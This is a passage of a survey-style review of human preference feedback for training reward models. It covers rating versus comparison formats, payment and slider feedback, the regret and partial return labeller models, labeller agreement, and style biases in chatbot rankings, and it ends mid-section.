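People judging language models' answers have longer items to assess and vaguer standards to apply. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people judge 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. One group rated each answer separately from 1 to 7. Another group compared the answers in each pair and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers pooled three people's judgements in each format and report that the two formats gave different results for about 59% of pairs.

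| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
| Equal in both formats | 13.3% |
| Equal in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the 59% are therefore pairs that tied in only one format. The two formats produced opposite winners in about 14% of all pairs. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time, which is still poor, since coin flips would match half the time. Across all pairs, including ties, agreement is only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of about 0.11.

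Different people did the rating and the comparing, so the format isn't the only possible cause of the disagreement. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called the pair equal. Agreement was 62.7%, close to the 63.1% between ratings and comparisons when scored the same way. So the two formats disagreed about as much as people who used the same format. The format probably still matters somewhat, since pooling three people's answers should remove some of the noise.

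Ratings also produced more ties than comparisons, 41% against 31%, partly because people gave many answers the top mark of 7. Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, try to avoid ties by having a judge describe what an answer lacks. Software then turns the similarity between the answer and the criticism into a rating. This method produces fewer ties and larger gaps between ratings than ordinary scoring does, though a larger gap is an improvement only if the better answer has the higher rating.

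In a further check, Bansal and colleagues collected ratings from 1 to 7 with both answers shown together. These disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, which suggests that seeing answers together matters more than whether people score or compare them. One of the gambling experiments also suggests this.

### Each format favours its own model

Bansal and colleagues then trained reward models on each format, using labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo because human labels were too expensive. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked one. People judged the chosen answers against those of a stronger model, either by comparing or by rating. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

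| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Rating | +5.0 | +4.3 |

The researchers conclude that each evaluation format favours the model trained on that format. This may be because people notice different things in each format. In one of their examples, people who compared two answers preferred the more detailed one and found the other dull, while people who rated the detailed answer marked it down for being too dense. A reward model trained on comparisons would pick more answers of that kind, and people comparing answers would prefer them.

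The evidence for this is uneven. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of around two percentage points, so chance could just about produce the 5.9-point lead for comparisons in the first row and could easily produce the 0.7-point lead for ratings in the second. Ties count as half a win, so a format with more ties pulls win rates towards 50% and hides real differences. A simpler reading is that the comparison-trained model was somewhat better and ratings were too coarse to show it. That model also cost more to train, with $600 spent on comparisons and $150 on ratings.

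*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) collected human comparisons for a set of answers that people had already rated, which allowed a fairer test of reward models trained on scores against those trained on comparisons. Its researchers say that nobody had tested the two kinds against each other on matched data before. They then combined the two, and the combined model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, ahead of more than 140 others at the time.

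### Asking how much better

A labeller can also compare two items and say how strongly she prefers one. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, let her answer with a slider. Suppose one clip of the table-clearing robot takes 10 seconds longer than another but has one breakage fewer. If she picks the slower clip, the software learns only that a breakage costs her more than 10 seconds. If she puts the slider halfway, it learns that

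$$(\text{cost of a breakage}) - (\text{cost of 10 seconds}) = 0.5\,\beta$$

where β is the smallest difference that she would call a strong preference. People differ in how readily they push a slider to the end, so the software estimates β along with the costs.

Wilde and colleagues prove that if people make no mistakes, a slider's worst-case error is never larger than that of plain choices on the same pairs, because the slider's position includes the choice. People do make mistakes, so the proof doesn't settle whether sliders work better in practice. But in two studies with a real robot that served drinks, the robot learned more effectively from sliders than from plain choices. These studies are among the better evidence for asking how strongly people prefer an option, because people supplied the answers.

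The simulated evidence from Cao and colleagues is weaker than it looks. With 1,400 labels, their walking robot earned about 1,000 more reward from graded comparisons than from plain ones, and four of their five robots did better. But the program that supplied the grades based the strength of each preference on the reward of the better clip alone, not on the difference between the two clips. Strength ran from 0.5, meaning no preference, to 1. On a scale where most clips earn between 0 and 100, a clip with a reward of 95 beats one with 94 at a strength of 0.975, while a clip with 40 beats one with 0 at a strength of only 0.70. Each label therefore combined a comparison with a score for the winner, and the gain may have come from the score.

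### A medical error against better style

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that comparisons between language models leave out essential information about how much better one response is than another. Suppose model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has better style on two others. Compared prompt by prompt, B wins two to one. A developer who values the medical correction at 100 and each style improvement at 0.2 should choose A, while one who values all three at 1 should choose B. Both developers would answer the three comparisons the same way, so an algorithm given only those answers has to recommend the same model to both, which is wrong for one of them.

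The theorem is that no algorithm can always find the best available model from comparisons of answers to the same prompt, however many comparisons it gets. Whitfill and Slocum also observed the trade-offs in practice when they trained a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. Across the 100 test prompts they followed, the average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it started.

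The theorem covers less than the paper's title suggests because it assumes that every comparison always comes out the same way. It therefore doesn't rule out inferring the strength of a preference from how often people disagree. Whitfill and Slocum object to that approach separately, because agreement doesn't measure importance and most data sets contain only one judgement per pair.

The theorem also covers only comparisons within a prompt. Someone could settle the question with a comparison across prompts, by asking the developer whether she would rather have the medical correction or both improvements in style. Choices between gambles would also work, and Whitfill and Slocum suggest them for future research. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that reward models learned more from comparisons between answers to different prompts than from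 comparisons between answers to the same prompt, though a reward model supplied the labels instead of people.

Whitfill and Slocum's own solution is to ask how much a labeller would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. If *w* is the payment, the reward model minimises

$$\sum \big(r(\text{better}) - r(\text{worse}) - w\big)^2$$

Five labellers gave more than 25,000 of these judgements. They reported that naming a price took them about 6 to 10% longer per item, but nobody measured the time.

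### What the payments assume

Payments identify the best model if an extra dollar is always worth the same to the labeller. This assumption is reasonable for small sums but less so for dangerous medical advice, because she can't offer more money than she has. Her budget therefore limits what she can offer in the cases where the size of her preference matters most.

Nobody actually paid anything, but Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which real and imaginary payments were not very different. If labellers exaggerated every payment by the same factor, it would do no harm, since multiplying all rewards by a constant doesn't change which model is best. Uneven exaggeration would be harmful, for example if people named generous sums for safety because it sounds right. In the experiments on preference reversals, prices also contradicted choices more often than other kinds of answers did,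 though here the labeller at least sees both responses before naming a price.

The researchers divided each labeller's payments by the standard deviation of those payments, even though money should already make different people's answers comparable. The labellers judged different prompts, so this would scale down the payments of a labeller who happened to get the serious ones. Some of the data isn't in money, because the researchers also tried asking for values relative to a reference improvement worth 1, and kept both kinds.

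A model trained on the payments predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons. This shows that the payments aren't just noise, but the lower error was expected because only the first model had been trained to predict payments. The researchers also argue that the payments contradict the Bradley–Terry model because they don't follow a logistic curve. This argument misunderstands the model, which assumes a logistic curve for the noise in judging a single pair, not for how the differences between many pairs are spread out.

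### Results after training on payments

The most convincing experiment used two imaginary models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeller could say which she preferred overall. Across 401 cases, payments led to the model she preferred 90% of the time, and comparisons did so 83% of the time. The two methods led to different models in 48 cases. She liked both models equally in 12 of those, and payments led to the one she preferred in 32 of the other 36.

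Counting wins usually gives the right answer, but when it conflicts with the payments, the payments are nearly always right. This result may look stronger than it is, for two reasons. A labeller who has just named three prices can add them up to decide which model she prefers. The researchers also tried several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising.

They then trained a real language model, Mistral-7B, on the labellers' data. The first four rows of the table show how often each version favoured the same answer as the labeller.

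| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All pairs, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern matches the theory's prediction that payments shift the model's effort from style to substance. But guessing would score 50% in the first row, so neither version had learned much about the labellers' preferences. The results also depend heavily on one training setting, which controls how far the model may move from its starting point. With a looser setting, the version with payments scored 65% and the version without them scored 50%. With a tighter one, both scored 34%, which is much worse than guessing and hard to explain. The version with payments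 did better on the weighted measure in every setting.

In a simulation that used exact values in place of human payments, training on values gave 50% more reward than training on comparisons. After 2,000 steps, training on values had already done better than training on comparisons had after 14,000. If people could accurately state how strongly they prefer something, it would clearly be worth asking them.

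### How reliable stated strength is

In many data sets for language models, people rate how strongly they prefer an answer with words such as "slightly better" or "much better". Researchers have recently begun to check whether these words mean anything. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged some pairs of answers twice. They picked the same answer again in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when they had first called it much better, and in 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it slightly better. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few cases it could be chance. The researchers considered only the "much better" judgements reliable enough to test their models on.

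*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found a similar pattern between people in HelpSteer3, a public set of human comparisons. When several annotators agreed on the better answer, the stronger their preference, the more likely another annotator was to agree. According to the paper, this doesn't establish that the steps on the scale are equal. That matters for trade-offs like the medical one, where the software has to weigh one "much better" against two cases of "slightly better".

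Labels of preference strength haven't helped much in training so far. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models on a data set in which people had marked each preference as clear or slight. Using these labels added 0.6 percentage points on RewardBench, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Response times didn't help either, although one might expect people to decide faster when the difference is large.

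Researchers can also use comparisons alone to ask how strong a preference is. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) presents two pairs of answers and asks in which pair one answer is more clearly better than the other. The labeler doesn't have to give a number or keep a scale in mind. However, the paper used GPT-4.1 as the labeler, and a person would have to read two prompts and four answers to make a single choice.

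## Experiments in which the labellers' intended objective is known

When a labeller picks one robot clip over another, usually nobody else knows exactly what she wants, so nobody can check whether her choice followed it. In a few experiments, the experimenters choose a reward function, teach it to the participants and collect their comparisons, without giving the learning software the reward function. They can then check the comparisons, and any policy trained on them, against the reward function they taught. This is the most direct test of whether people's preferences follow an objective.

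### A van, some coins and a sheep

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), people judged the driving of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid of streets. The van loses 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 point and a roadblock subtracts 1. Coins never run out, but they can at best cancel the penalty for moving. The van gains 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either ends the episode. The researchers wanted bad driving to be easy to spot and the best route to be hard to work out, as in many real tasks.

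Participants, recruited online, learned the rewards as sums of money. They drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, then twice on the map used in the experiment. Each person then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long. They could choose one segment, mark the two as equal or say that they couldn't tell.

The researchers started with 143 people and kept 50, who had given 1,812 usable comparisons. They removed 58 people for poor answers to a quiz about the game, and another 35 for preferring, at least once, a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. Strict screening makes sense here because the test only works on people who understand the objective. But 41% of those who passed the quiz still favoured, at least once, the outcome with the largest penalty in the game.

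### Partial return and regret

The standard training method assumes that people compare segments by their partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within the segment. For a segment of *n* steps, that is

$$\text{partial return} = r_0 + r_1 + \cdots + r_{n-1}$$

Suppose one van drives three moves towards its destination on ordinary road, and another drives three moves directly away from it. Both have a partial return of −3, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will choose each van half the time, but most people would surely choose the first.

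Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions. Write *V*\*(*s*) for the highest return that anyone could get from state *s* onwards. If nothing in the world happens at random, then

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \big(r_0 + \cdots + r_{n-1} + V^*(s_n)\big)$$

The bracketed expression is what the van has earned plus the most it can still earn. The first van has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 6, because it has wasted three moves and needs three more to get back. The Bradley–Terry formula works as before, except that the segment with the lower regret is now more likely to be chosen.

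The paper's main example is a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one clip, the car is about to crash badly into the wall, but the clip ends before it does. In the other, a car that was about to crash ends up with only a scrape. Suppose a scrape has a reward of −1 and a crash has a reward of −50.

| | Best return at the start | Rewards in the clip | Best return at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
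| Heading for the wall | 0 | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| Escaping with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but the second has much lower regret because the driver did as well as anyone could have.

When outcomes are partly random, the definition has to separate decisions from luck. Let *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) be the highest expected return after taking action *a* in state *s*. Then

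$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return but also positive regret, because buying a ticket loses money on average.

The regret model assumes that labellers can recognise good decisions, which Knox and colleagues say is less likely where people have little expertise.

### Which model fits the choices

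The researchers knew the true rewards, so they could calculate the probability each model assigned to people's actual answers. The table gives the average cross-entropy loss on held-out comparisons and converts it into a typical probability.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Regret's three parts, with fitted weights | 0.548 | 58% |

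Regret fits people's choices better than partial return does. Among pairs of segments with the same difference in partial return, their choices still depended on how much the van's prospects had improved or worsened, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. So people consider where a segment leads as well as the reward within it.

None of the models predicts individual choices well, though two features of the data make the predictions look worse than they are. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which partial return and regret disagree, and when someone marks two segments as equal, no model can have a loss below 0.693 for that pair. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, didn't improve the fit.

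In the model in the last row of the table, the weights were 0.34 for the rewards in the segment, 0.32 for the best return available at the end and −0.18 for the best return available at the start. Under the regret model all three would be the same size, but people gave the van's starting point only about half as much weight as the other two terms.

Suppose two vans both drive perfectly for three moves, but one starts ten moves nearer the destination. Both have zero regret, so the regret model predicts an even split. With the fitted weights, the van that started nearer has an advantage of 10 × (0.32 − 0.18) = 1.4, so about 80% of people should choose it. To some extent, people were judging the van's situation instead of its driving. Wirth and colleagues warned of this confusion. An owner makes the same mistake by preferring the clip with the nearly bare table even though the robot in it is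 standing still.

### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments would lead to a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. They prove that the regret model is identifiable. Segments containing only optimal decisions have zero regret, and all other segments have more. The optimal segments are therefore exactly those that no other segment beats more than half the time, and together they show which actions are best in every state. The proof holds even if people never make mistakes.

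The partial return model is not identifiable in general, and the paper gives three situations in which it fails. In one, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. A labeller who always picks the higher partial return prefers winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing. She would give the same answers if the prize were 9, even though the risky action is worth taking for a prize of 11 but not for 9. If she judged by regret, she would prefer the risky action when the prize was 11, even if it lost, and the safe action when the prize was 9, even if the risky action won.

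In the second situation, episodes vary in length, so the missing constant matters, but comparisons of equally long segments can't reveal it. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is partly why researchers so often give every task a fixed length. In the third, segments are a single step long and so contain no information about the discount factor.

Regret has this advantage because the labeller does more of the work. A person who judges by regret has already worked out the best decision, so the software can learn from her comparisons how to do the task as well as what the task is. The theorem also guarantees correct behaviour only in the environment where she made the comparisons.

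### Policies trained on the comparisons

The missing constant mattered a great deal in practice. The researchers first collected 1,437 comparisons in which both segments of each pair contained the same number of moves before the episode ended. They scored the trained policies on a scale where 1 is optimal and 0 is what a van moving at random achieves. The reward function learned with the regret model led to a score of 0.999, while the one learned with partial return led to −12.7.

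The software could not determine from these pairs whether an extra move was good or bad. The researchers therefore collected more comparisons purely to help the partial return model, including pairs in which one episode ended sooner. They also set the reward after an episode ends to zero. Using zero requires an assumption about what people think happens afterwards. Someone who expects the van to go on to another paid delivery wouldn't value that time at zero.

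With the extra data, both models led to near-optimal driving when they had about 180 or more comparisons. With 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model succeeded more often. The learned rewards also worked on 100 new maps with the same rules, where the regret model did better at some data set sizes and about equally well at others.

Other tests used artificial preferences, which a program generated by following each model exactly. With 30 comparisons on each of 100 random maps, the regret model led to near-optimal policies on 83 maps and the partial return model on 73. With 3,000 comparisons per map, the figures were 96 and 91.

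So even the wrong account of how people compare can be good enough, given plenty of well-chosen comparisons, which may be why methods based on partial return have worked as well as they have. Using regret also takes much more computation, because the software has to work out the best possible behaviour under every reward function it considers. Knox and colleagues approximated this with 70 policies prepared in advance, for a reward with only six components. This would be hard to do for a robot with dozens of joints.

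### Changing how people answer

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the delivery game to try three ways of getting people to give preferences that fit a chosen model, instead of changing the model.

In the first experiment, people saw each segment's partial return or regret but were not told to use it. In the second, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised choosing by it. The third changed only the question. A control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while others were asked either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", meant to elicit preferences based on partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to elicit preferences based on regret.

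| Intervention | People per group | Answers closer to partial return | Answers closer to regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number on the screen | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, judging another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Different question | 9 | Slightly | Not clearly |

In the third row, people learned the method with the van and then judged a spaceship flying to Earth, with different rewards. Those who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the method. The untrained group's answers matched regret more closely than the trained partial-return group's answers matched partial return. This repeats Knox and colleagues' main finding in a second game.

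Rewording the question can also have unexpected effects. In a version of the game where tunnels moved the van to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped people would judge a segment by how it turned out, including the effect of luck. Instead, the answers moved significantly towards regret, which excludes that effect.

In the researchers' graphs, rewards learned from the steered answers usually led to better policies. This was true even for the people trained in regret on the other game, whose answers hadn't moved towards regret, so the graphs may partly reflect luck. The significance tests also overstate the evidence, because they treat all answers as independent although each person gave dozens. This matters most in the experiments with only nine or ten people per group. Training may also have done more than change how people answer, since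 only 1 of the 11 people taught to calculate regret failed the checks on understanding and attention, compared with 9 of 19 in the control group.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they want to change how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. This is easy to defend in their experiments because they set the goal, so answers that lead to better driving under that goal are better measurements.

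Training labellers to follow a preference model is harder to defend when the goal is their own. Suppose the owner of the table-clearing robot learns to compare clips by counting dishes removed and subtracting glasses broken. Her answers will fit the partial return model well. But if she used to mark the robot down for swinging plates over her guests' heads, she will now stop, and the reward model will never learn to penalise this. She also needs to know how many removed dishes make up for one broken glass, and the comparisons were supposed to reveal that number. Even in the spaceship experiment, the researchers taught people the new rewards before asking for comparisons.

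Rewording the question is less risky, since it doesn't tell labellers what to value. "Which do you prefer?" can mean the better outcome or the better decision. Researchers who choose one meaning, word the question accordingly and fit the matching model fix a real mismatch between how labellers read the question and how the model interprets their answers. They should still let labellers object when the question leaves something out.

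### When labellers misunderstand the world

To judge a decision, people have to predict what it will lead to, and their predictions can be wrong. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (2026), Shaheen, West and Zhang tested what happens to feedback when people's beliefs about the world change but the goal stays the same. They randomly assigned 211 people, mostly students, to different versions of a game in which an elf has to reach a cookie without falling off a cliff. Some read that the ground was stable, while others read that it was slippery and that the elf might slide off if her path ran along an edge.

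Participants then gave three kinds of feedback on planned routes. They chose between two routes, dragged parts of a route to correct it, and placed obstacles that forced the elf to stop and plan again. They never saw the elf carry out a plan, so nothing could correct their beliefs.

People who had read that the ground was slippery preferred more roundabout routes. Their feedback differed from the other group's by about one standard deviation, whether the pictures showed grass or ice. The researchers found no clear difference between the three kinds of feedback, so using corrections instead of comparisons would probably not remove the problem.

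The researchers also asked participants how likely the elf was to slip. Changes in this belief accounted for a little over half of the effect on the grassy maps and about a third on the icy maps. These shares are less certain than the total effect, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random but not the beliefs. Some participants may also have taken the warning as a hint about which route to choose.

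The usual methods assume that the labeller understands the world correctly, so they treat a mistaken belief as a preference. If the owner of the table-clearing robot thinks her toughened glasses are fragile, she will choose clips in which the robot handles them slowly. The reward model will then learn to reward slowness, which will make the robot slow with the steel pans too. Shaheen and colleagues suggest estimating people's beliefs along with their rewards. When somebody knows what the owner has got wrong, it would be simpler to tell her that the glasses are toughened.

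Someone who judges strictly by partial return needs no forecast, because she counts only what happens in the clip. Someone who judges by regret has to imagine what would have happened otherwise and what will happen next. Knox and colleagues' participants had driven the van themselves and knew the rules, so their forecasts were probably quite good. Regret also assumes that the robot will act perfectly once the clip ends, which a labeller may doubt after watching it make mistakes. Dandekar and colleagues found that people's choices depend on what they believe an agent is capable of.

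### Preferring the clip with the lower return

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) introduces a robotics method that starts from a rough handwritten reward and uses comparisons to learn a correction. Most of the tests used artificial preferences, but for one task, in which a simulated robot arm opens a window, five volunteers compared clips side by side. Each clip's total reward appeared above it as a reference for close cases, yet volunteers still chose clips that had earned less.

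The researchers show a pair of clips and report that in comparisons of this kind, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total reward. They explain that a movement can earn a high reward and still look clumsy or indirect. They don't say how many such pairs there were or how often people chose this way, so this is more an illustration than a measurement. The volunteers had received a description of the task and a short practice round, but nobody had taught them the reward function, so they had no particular reason to follow it.

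It would be odd to call the volunteers' choices mistakes. The official reward for this task depends on how far the window has moved and how close the robot's hand is to the handle. It does not measure how smooth or direct the movement is, which the volunteers could see and apparently cared about. Christiano and colleagues' labellers also departed from the official reward in the driving game, and the agent learned better as a result.

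Another possible explanation, unrelated to style, is that people judge the clips by regret. The window robot earns reward at every step for being in a good position, so a clip in which it dawdles beside an almost open window can earn more than one in which it starts far away and goes straight for the handle. Someone who prefers the second clip may still want exactly what the official reward describes.

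A labeller's choice can contradict the total reward for at least three reasons. She may have made a mistake, judged decisions instead of totals, or wanted something the reward left out. Researchers can separate the first two when they have taught her the objective. When labellers bring their own aims, a single choice isn't enough to identify the reason. Researchers can ask the labeller why she chose as she did, and check whether she and others make the same choice again. A better test is to train one policy on the official reward and another on her comparisons, then let her watch both do the whole job. If she would accept a slower robot in return for less clumsy movement, the official reward was missing something, and if she wouldn't, she was reacting to how the clip looked.

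### What a clip doesn't show

The map in the delivery game shows everything that matters, including the bricks, coins, sheep and destination, so a careful participant could work out the regret of any segment. But a video of a real robot may not show how hard the gripper is squeezing, how much energy the motors use or whether a joint is wearing out. It also ends before later consequences appear, such as a ring on the shelf from a glass the robot put away wet.

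If two clips look the same, people can only guess between them, and more comparisons won't show which one strains the motors. The result can be worse when something people can't see accompanies something they like. A robot that scrubs a plate harder may look more thorough, so a reward model trained on people's choices could learn to favour force, up to the point where plates crack. In the BIRD study, human ratings matched benchmark scores poorly for the patient-care robots, partly because viewers couldn't see contact or force.

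Judging by regret doesn't solve this problem, because regret depends on how good the situation is at the end of the clip, and people can't judge that from features they can't see. The software often has better information than the labeller. One of the simulated robots in Cao and colleagues' other tests, a four-legged walker, receives 24 force and torque readings at every step. A reward model can take these readings as input, but it will learn little about them from people's choices if people never see them.

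Showing labellers sensor readings, such as the force of a grip, might help. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people use numbers they see beside a clip, even without being told to. Unlike partial return or regret, grip force can be shown without knowing the true reward in advance, because a sensor can measure it. The labeller would also need to know how much force is too much. Later consequences are harder to show, since somebody has to wait for them or predict them.

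### From taught objectives to people's own

Participants in these experiments had several advantages over ordinary labellers. They all had the same exact objective, which had only a few parts, and they had just practised pursuing it. The researchers could also remove people who hadn't understood it. A company that asks people what they want from a robot can't remove anyone this way, because it has no known objective to check their answers against. Its labellers may disagree with one another, or may not have decided how much extra time the robot should take to avoid breaking a glass.

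In other ways the experiments were harder than real life. Participants had learned what a coin and a brick were worth only minutes before and had to combine these values in their heads, whereas the owner of the table-clearing robot has known for years what a well-cleared table looks like. People's own feelings may also affect their choices, as well as the objective they were taught. Some participants might dislike seeing a van hit a sheep whatever its effect on the reward, which would make them seem to follow the reward better than they do.

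People may also answer differently when they know what their answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should follow. Such answers reflect how people want machines to behave, which is arguably what a developer should ask about but may differ from what those people would choose for themselves.

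The exact figures, such as the 180 comparisons that were enough for good driving, apply to a small game with a six-part reward. The finding that people look ahead is more likely to hold elsewhere, because anyone who cares how a task turns out, whatever the objective, has a reason to consider what is likely to happen after a clip ends.

How much the distinction between regret and partial return matters depends on what people compare. If two segments start from the same situation and run to the end of the task, and nothing happens at random, the difference in their regret equals the difference in their partial return. This is roughly the case when people compare two complete answers to a single question from a chatbot user. The distinction is important when they compare parts of a longer job, such as a few turns of a conversation or the first hour of a software agent's work.

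## Evidence from preference data collected for language models

Companies that train chatbots on comparisons tell their labellers to prefer answers that are helpful, truthful and harmless. They have no formula for how helpful an answer is, or for how much help makes up for a small risk of harm. Knox and colleagues could calculate the right choice for their delivery van, but nobody can do that for a pair of chatbot answers, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers can check whether labellers agree, look for what preferred answers have in common, and see what happens to a model trained to produce answers that labellers approve of.

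### How often labellers agree

The first results were poor. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers picked the best of four texts. They chose the same text as one of the paper's authors 44% of the time in a sentiment task and 38% of the time for summaries, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

OpenAI then worked more closely with its labellers for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which people compared two summaries of the same text. When pairs that someone called equal are left out, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Two labellers agreed on 72% of the training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports similar agreement on chatbot answers, with 73% among the labellers who produced the training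 data and 77% among a separate group who had not taken the screening test.

An agreement rate of 72% can come about in several ways. Suppose every pair has a better answer, and each labeller independently picks it with probability *p*. Two labellers then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which equals 0.72 when *p* is about 0.83. But two labellers would also agree 72% of the time if 44% of pairs were obvious and they tossed a coin for the rest.

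Majority voting helps to tell these cases apart. If people chose at random, a majority of three labellers would agree with a researcher no more often than a single labeller does. If everyone, including the researcher, were right 83% of the time, the majority would agree with the researcher 78% of the time. In the summarisation data, taking the majority of three raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, which means that much of the disagreement was over pairs where most people preferred the same summary. Voting can't show whether an outvoted labeller made a mistake or had different tastes.

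Agreement in newer data is no higher, though the tasks have changed. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Any two of them agreed 71% of the time, and all three agreed on 58% of pairs. Human annotators in *TaP* (2025) agreed nearly 80% of the time. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged 120 pairs. In 63% of the disagreements between them, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. When two people both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68.

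One recent data set has much higher agreement, partly because its makers removed some of the disagreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 comparisons, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements most. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three judgements closest to each other and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. If five people answer −2, −2, −1, 1 and 2, the data set keeps the first three judgements, records that the first answer is better, and leaves out the two people who preferred the second.

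### Why agreement is a poor test of the objective

Labellers can agree because they share a habit or because they follow the same incomplete instructions. The 2022 project told its labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". Even if the labellers had agreed perfectly on the training data, their labels would have reflected priorities that the developers did not fully hold.

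Language models used as judges show how a shared bias can raise agreement. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three such models agreed with each other about 80% of the time but with people only about 70%. All three favoured whichever answer came second, although the order was random.

Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the data is bad either. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, such as lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, from disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experience. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined pairs that labellers disagreed on and found many disputes about formatting, personal taste in creative writing and similar requests, and whether and how a chatbot should refuse. A developer who treats all these disagreements as errors will train on the majority's taste.

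Asking the same person twice gives some idea of how much disagreement is noise, because a person's lasting tastes can't explain why she changes her answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who judged pairs twice, three days apart, chose the same side 68% of the time overall. However, the test counted a switch to "about the same" as a change.

### Long, tidy and confident answers

Much of the evidence about style comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two models and vote for one. The site ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. In 2024, LMSYS, the group that ran it, published a second ranking that adjusts for an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. Arena, as the site is now called, describes this as giving length a score of its own, as if it were another contestant. The difference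 in value in the Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

$$v_A - v_B + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \cdots$$

Each *x* measures how far the two answers differ in one feature, and each β measures how much voters reward that feature.

A 2025 update from LMArena, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, also adjusts the ranking for emoji and emotional tone. The coefficient for length was 0.24, about eight times the one for headings. Between otherwise equal models, one extra unit on the length measure raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

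The regression adjusts for length without distinguishing padding from substance. A longer answer may win because it covers something the shorter one missed, and adjusting for length then takes away credit the model deserves. Even so, a training method can exploit a small bias in the labels. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that making less than 1% of the data favour a format was enough to bias a reward model significantly.

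Experiments that deliberately change the style are more convincing. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, first had crowdworkers score 900 texts, most of them written by language models, from 1 to 5. A separate group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

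The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to write confidently or cautiously, and collected judgements of 1,500 new answers. They checked a sample of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

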